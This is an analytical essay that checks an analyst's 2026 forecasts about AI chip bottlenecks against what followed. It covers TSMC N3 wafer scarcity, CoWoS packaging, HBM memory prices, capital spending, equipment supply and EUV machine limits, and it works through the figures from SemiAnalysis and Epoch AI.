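SemiAnalysis soon took the same view of TSMC as O'Laughlin had in January. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues called wafer production the dominant limit on AI chips. Supply was tightest for the N3 process. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Meta had moved or were moving their accelerators to it, and Nvidia's new CPUs and network switches needed it too. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would leave little for phone and PC chips.

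To make more wafers, TSMC needed more cleanroom, the dust-free space where chipmaking machines stand, and it had none to spare. It was moving some production steps to other factories, and its N3 lines were due to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of the year. CoWoS packaging was still in short supply, but the shortage was easing. TSMC saw no point in building packaging lines for wafers it didn't have, and customers could also turn to Amkor, ASE or Intel for packaging.

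These are the firm's estimates, and it is unclear how far O'Laughlin shares them. Metacast's *The AI Silicon Shortage Explained* (2026) lists him among the speakers on a SemiAnalysis podcast of 27 March, which traced the shortage from packaging to wafers. But the episode's own description does not mention him, and the summary does not attribute any particular view to him. His January outlook is better evidence of his views.

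### How many GPUs a phone wafer is worth

Chiam and colleagues thought phones were the most likely source of extra wafers, because expensive memory was already hurting phone sales. Phone chips were due to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. They estimated that if TSMC used a quarter of those wafers for accelerators instead, it could make about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7.

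A quarter of 437,000 is 109,250 wafers, so the estimate implies 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer, which looks low. A Rubin GPU has two logic dies, each close to the largest size a lithography machine can print. About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer, enough for 30 GPUs. If defects alone explained the difference, only about one die in five would work, a very poor yield for a process family that has been shipping since 2023.

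The public part of the report gives neither the yield nor the number of dies per wafer, but it does list the other N3 chips in a Rubin system: the CPU, several kinds of network switch and the signal processors for optical links. The estimate probably counts these chips too, judging by Patel's statement the same month, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 N3 wafers. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, that is 352,000 GPUs, or 2.8 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the data centre. At 30 per wafer, it would be 1.65 million GPUs at about 600 watts each, which is less than an H100 uses on its own.

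So the firm's figures agree with each other, but the other chips probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if they used as much silicon as the GPUs, a wafer would hold enough for 15 GPUs, and 43% of the silicon would have to work to give 6.4 GPUs per wafer. The rest probably comes from yields and other assumptions that SemiAnalysis hasn't published.

The number of GPUs per wafer affects which supply is smallest. If a wafer yields 12 GPUs, the same transfer would add 1.3 million of them, and HBM would run out sooner. Chiam and colleagues warned that customers with extra wafers would quickly need more HBM. Packaging also remained a constraint. In July TSMC's management said packaging capacity was still short, according to *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of its earnings call. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported that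 both were tight.

TSMC's wafers were clearly scarce, so O'Laughlin's foundry forecast was right in a loose sense. It may also have been right in the stricter sense that more wafers alone would have meant more accelerators, but the supplies of wafers, packaging and memory were too closely matched for public figures to prove this.

### Whether TSMC refused to add capacity

Taken literally, this part of the forecast was wrong. In January TSMC (2026) put its capital spending for 2025 at $40.9 billion, and it planned $52–56 billion for 2026. It later raised the budget to $60–64 billion, about 52% above 2025 at the midpoint. It also broke with its own practice. TSMC doesn't normally add to a process that has reached its target capacity, but in April its chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced an expansion of N3, as TrendForce (2026) reported. By October the list of new N3 factories had grown to four,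 according to 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's earnings call:

| New N3 factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

None of them could help in 2026. In April, Wei said a foundry needs two to three years to build a factory and another one or two to reach mass production, according to Focus Taiwan. To increase output sooner, TSMC converted 5-nanometre machines to N3 and got more wafers out of existing lines.

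The shortage therefore resulted from decisions made several years earlier. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, published in January 2026, that TSMC did not believe in the AI boom when its customers did. Its capital spending jumped in 2021, then stayed roughly flat and fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, while the big cloud companies sharply increased theirs. Wei said that the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to that year's supply and only a little to 2027's, and that he was aiming to increase supply in 2028 and 2029. By the time O'Laughlin made his forecast for 2026, TSMC would have struggled to add enough supply that year to make it wrong.

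Thompson considers TSMC's caution rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital costs, so if demand disappears, the depreciation remains and spare capacity pushes prices down for years. Wei admitted he was "very nervous" about the budget and said a careless investment would be a disaster. But TSMC's caution shifts the risk to the cloud companies. If TSMC builds too little, they lose the revenue they would have earned from the missing chips, which Thompson thinks could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He concludes that begging TSMC to build faster is futile, and that only the threat of losing business to Intel or Samsung would work.

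Events since then partly support him. In October Wei said that TSMC did not want to leave business to others. By then Samsung had won some of Tesla's chips and a place in Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, and Amazon and Google were starting to use Intel's packaging. These gains also fit O'Laughlin's expectation that TSMC's rivals would benefit. Still, TSMC's budget has grown largely in step with sales, which makes it more ambitious than before but not a reckless bet on AI. The company's results and guidance imply revenue of about $176 billion for 2026, so its capital spending is about 35% of revenue, compared with around 30% over the previous three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

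TSMC now blames its equipment suppliers for its shortage of wafers. *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) reports that on 4 December, at the groundbreaking for another Arizona factory, Wei told customers he had no extra wafers and pointed to the chief executives of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials in the audience. "They did not give us enough tools," he said, in the version quoted in *'They did not give us enough tools'* (Edser, 2026). His tone was joking, but the complaint has some substance. In October ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, said that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026). TSMC had also finished the building for its second Arizona factory and was installing machines there, so that site no longer lacked cleanroom space.

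But the equipment shortage is at least partly a delayed result of TSMC's own caution. The company's need for machines nearly doubled in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*, and suppliers of such complicated machines can't double their output that fast. They had little reason to prepare for the increase after years of flat spending by TSMC, their largest foundry customer.

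### Memory prices and equipment sales

O'Laughlin's forecast that memory prices would ease in the second half of 2026 has been less accurate. In September, *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) still described shortages across several industries, caused by AI's demand for HBM. Wei said in October that rising component prices continued to hurt consumer products.

Component prices in general are only an indirect guide to DRAM prices, so this doesn't rule out the milder reading of his forecast, that memory prices kept rising but more slowly. If "relief" meant cheaper memory, the forecast was probably wrong.

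He had expected higher memory prices to reduce phone sales, and by March Chiam and colleagues saw signs of this. But lower phone and PC sales free little memory. They calculated that a 10% cut in consumer shipments would release about 11 billion gigabits, or 3% of the year's DRAM demand. A 15% cut, the most they expected, would release about 4%. Their figures put HBM at roughly 9% of all bits, so the freed memory would equal less than half of HBM demand, even before allowing for the extra wafers that HBM needs.

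Meanwhile, each AI system needed more memory. Nvidia's Rubin GPU carries 50% more HBM than the original version of its predecessor, Blackwell, and the CPU paired with it has three times as much ordinary DRAM as the previous CPU. Memory makers had also probably planned for a consumer decline of that size. Chiam and colleagues therefore thought in March that the shortage was unlikely to ease soon. They were right, though they had two more months of information than O'Laughlin.

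The failure of this forecast also undermines his forecast for shares. He expected memory stocks to fall as the memory shortage eased, and there was little sign of that by October. Technology shares had at least one bad day, on 15 October, when Taiwan's main index had its sixth-largest daily loss in points, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). But a general sell-off is different from the rotation he described.

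It is too early to judge his forecast of 30–40% growth in spending on wafer fab equipment, because the period he had in mind runs until June 2027. Demand looks strong enough to meet it. If TSMC accounts for a quarter of all equipment spending, as in the earlier example, and its equipment purchases grow at the same 52% rate as its budget, it contributes 13 percentage points of growth. Other buyers would then have to increase their spending by 23–36% to meet the forecast, rather than the 40–53% needed if TSMC had not increased its spending.

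Deliveries are the greater risk, because O'Laughlin could be right about the orders and sales could still fall short if the machines arrive late. In March Patel put ASML's capacity at about 70 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines in 2026 and 80 in 2027, a rise of only 14%. Total equipment spending can grow faster than that, because EUV machines are only one type of equipment and their price is rising.

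### Rival accounts of the limit

Other analysts identify different bottlenecks, partly because they are considering different years. The research group Epoch AI compared the 2025 supply of each main input with the amounts used by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The four companies used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, which Epoch defined as those made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes. Epoch concluded that packaging and HBM were the main bottlenecks.

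The CoWoS result is persuasive evidence of scarcity because Epoch measured use against estimated capacity, and a share above 90% leaves little slack. The HBM result is weaker evidence because Epoch measured supply in dollars, using Micron's market-size estimates, so the share mostly shows who bought HBM. Four companies could buy 90% of a product even if its makers had idle production lines. Other evidence, such as Micron and SK Hynix selling out in advance, better supports the claim of an HBM shortage.

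AI could have used a low share of logic wafers in 2025 and still faced a shortage in 2026. Twelve per cent of Epoch's total is about 400,000 wafers. If phone chips take no more than 40% of N3 output, SemiAnalysis's figures imply at least 650,000 N3 wafers for AI in 2026, including CPUs and networking chips. Blackwell GPUs also need older 5-nanometre-class wafers. AI demand was growing fast and concentrating on N3, and TSMC can't quickly convert the rest of its advanced capacity to that process.

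Patel looks further ahead and expects EUV machines to become the limit by 2028 or 2029. These machines print the finest layers of a chip, and only ASML makes them. His argument rests on a calculation:

1. A gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, each of which goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes.
2. Another 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
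3. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt per year therefore takes about three and a half machines.
4. ASML's customers had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026. With output rising to slightly over 100 a year by 2030, they would have about 700, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if every machine worked for AI.

Two hundred gigawatts is a high limit. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use about a quarter of the total. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need EUV machines, which lowers the limit, but Patel left out improvements in the machines' speed, which would raise it. The calculation shows that EUV output could eventually limit growth, but not when, because that depends on how fast everything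 else expands. ASML's October warning suggests that the machines may be scarce earlier than Patel thought. Wei's complaint in December also covered Lam and Applied Materials, whose machines etch and deposit material rather than print patterns.

O'Laughlin suggested that electricity would be the next limit once chip supply stabilised. Supply had not stabilised by December, so his suggestion hasn't had a fair test. In June, Wei listed power among the bottlenecks, according to *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (Chen, 2026). But in October he said TSMC had sent its own staff to check construction and power at American data centres and that the findings were good. TSMC has a strong reason to check carefully, since it would be left with spare factories if its customers couldn't switch on their chips.

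### Why computing power is growing more slowly

AI computing power has kept growing fast despite these shortages. In "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold.

Growth in packaging capacity explains the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power fairly well. Using figures from industry sources, Epoch put CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later, which is growth of 2.2 times a year at the midpoints. Over 90% of the capacity was in use in 2025, so accelerator output could hardly have grown much faster than packaging capacity. Slightly more computing power per CoWoS wafer would account for the difference between 2.2 and 2.5.

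The sixfold growth of 2023 would have been hard to sustain in any case. The industry started that year from a small base, TSMC had idle logic lines, and buyers were switching from the A100 to the much faster H100. Money would also have become a limit before long. Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years while raising prices by 50% to 100%, so a dollar buys about 1.2 to 1.6 times as much computing power each year. At that rate, sixfold growth would require spending to rise about four- or fivefold every year. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend around $600 billion between them in 2026, and growing sixfold again would have required them to spend more than $2 trillion in 2027.

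Supply limits therefore explain well why growth has stayed near 2.5-fold while customers were asking for more, but they only partly explain the drop from the 2023 rate. The N3 shortage explains very little of that drop so far. Epoch's data end in mid-2026, and TSMC makes logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, so chips sold by then came mostly from wafers made before the shortage became severe. Its effect should be clearer in sales from late 2026 and 2027, before most of the new factories open. In October, Wei said that demand was still rising along with TSMC's capacity and that he couldn't tell whether the gap between them would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).
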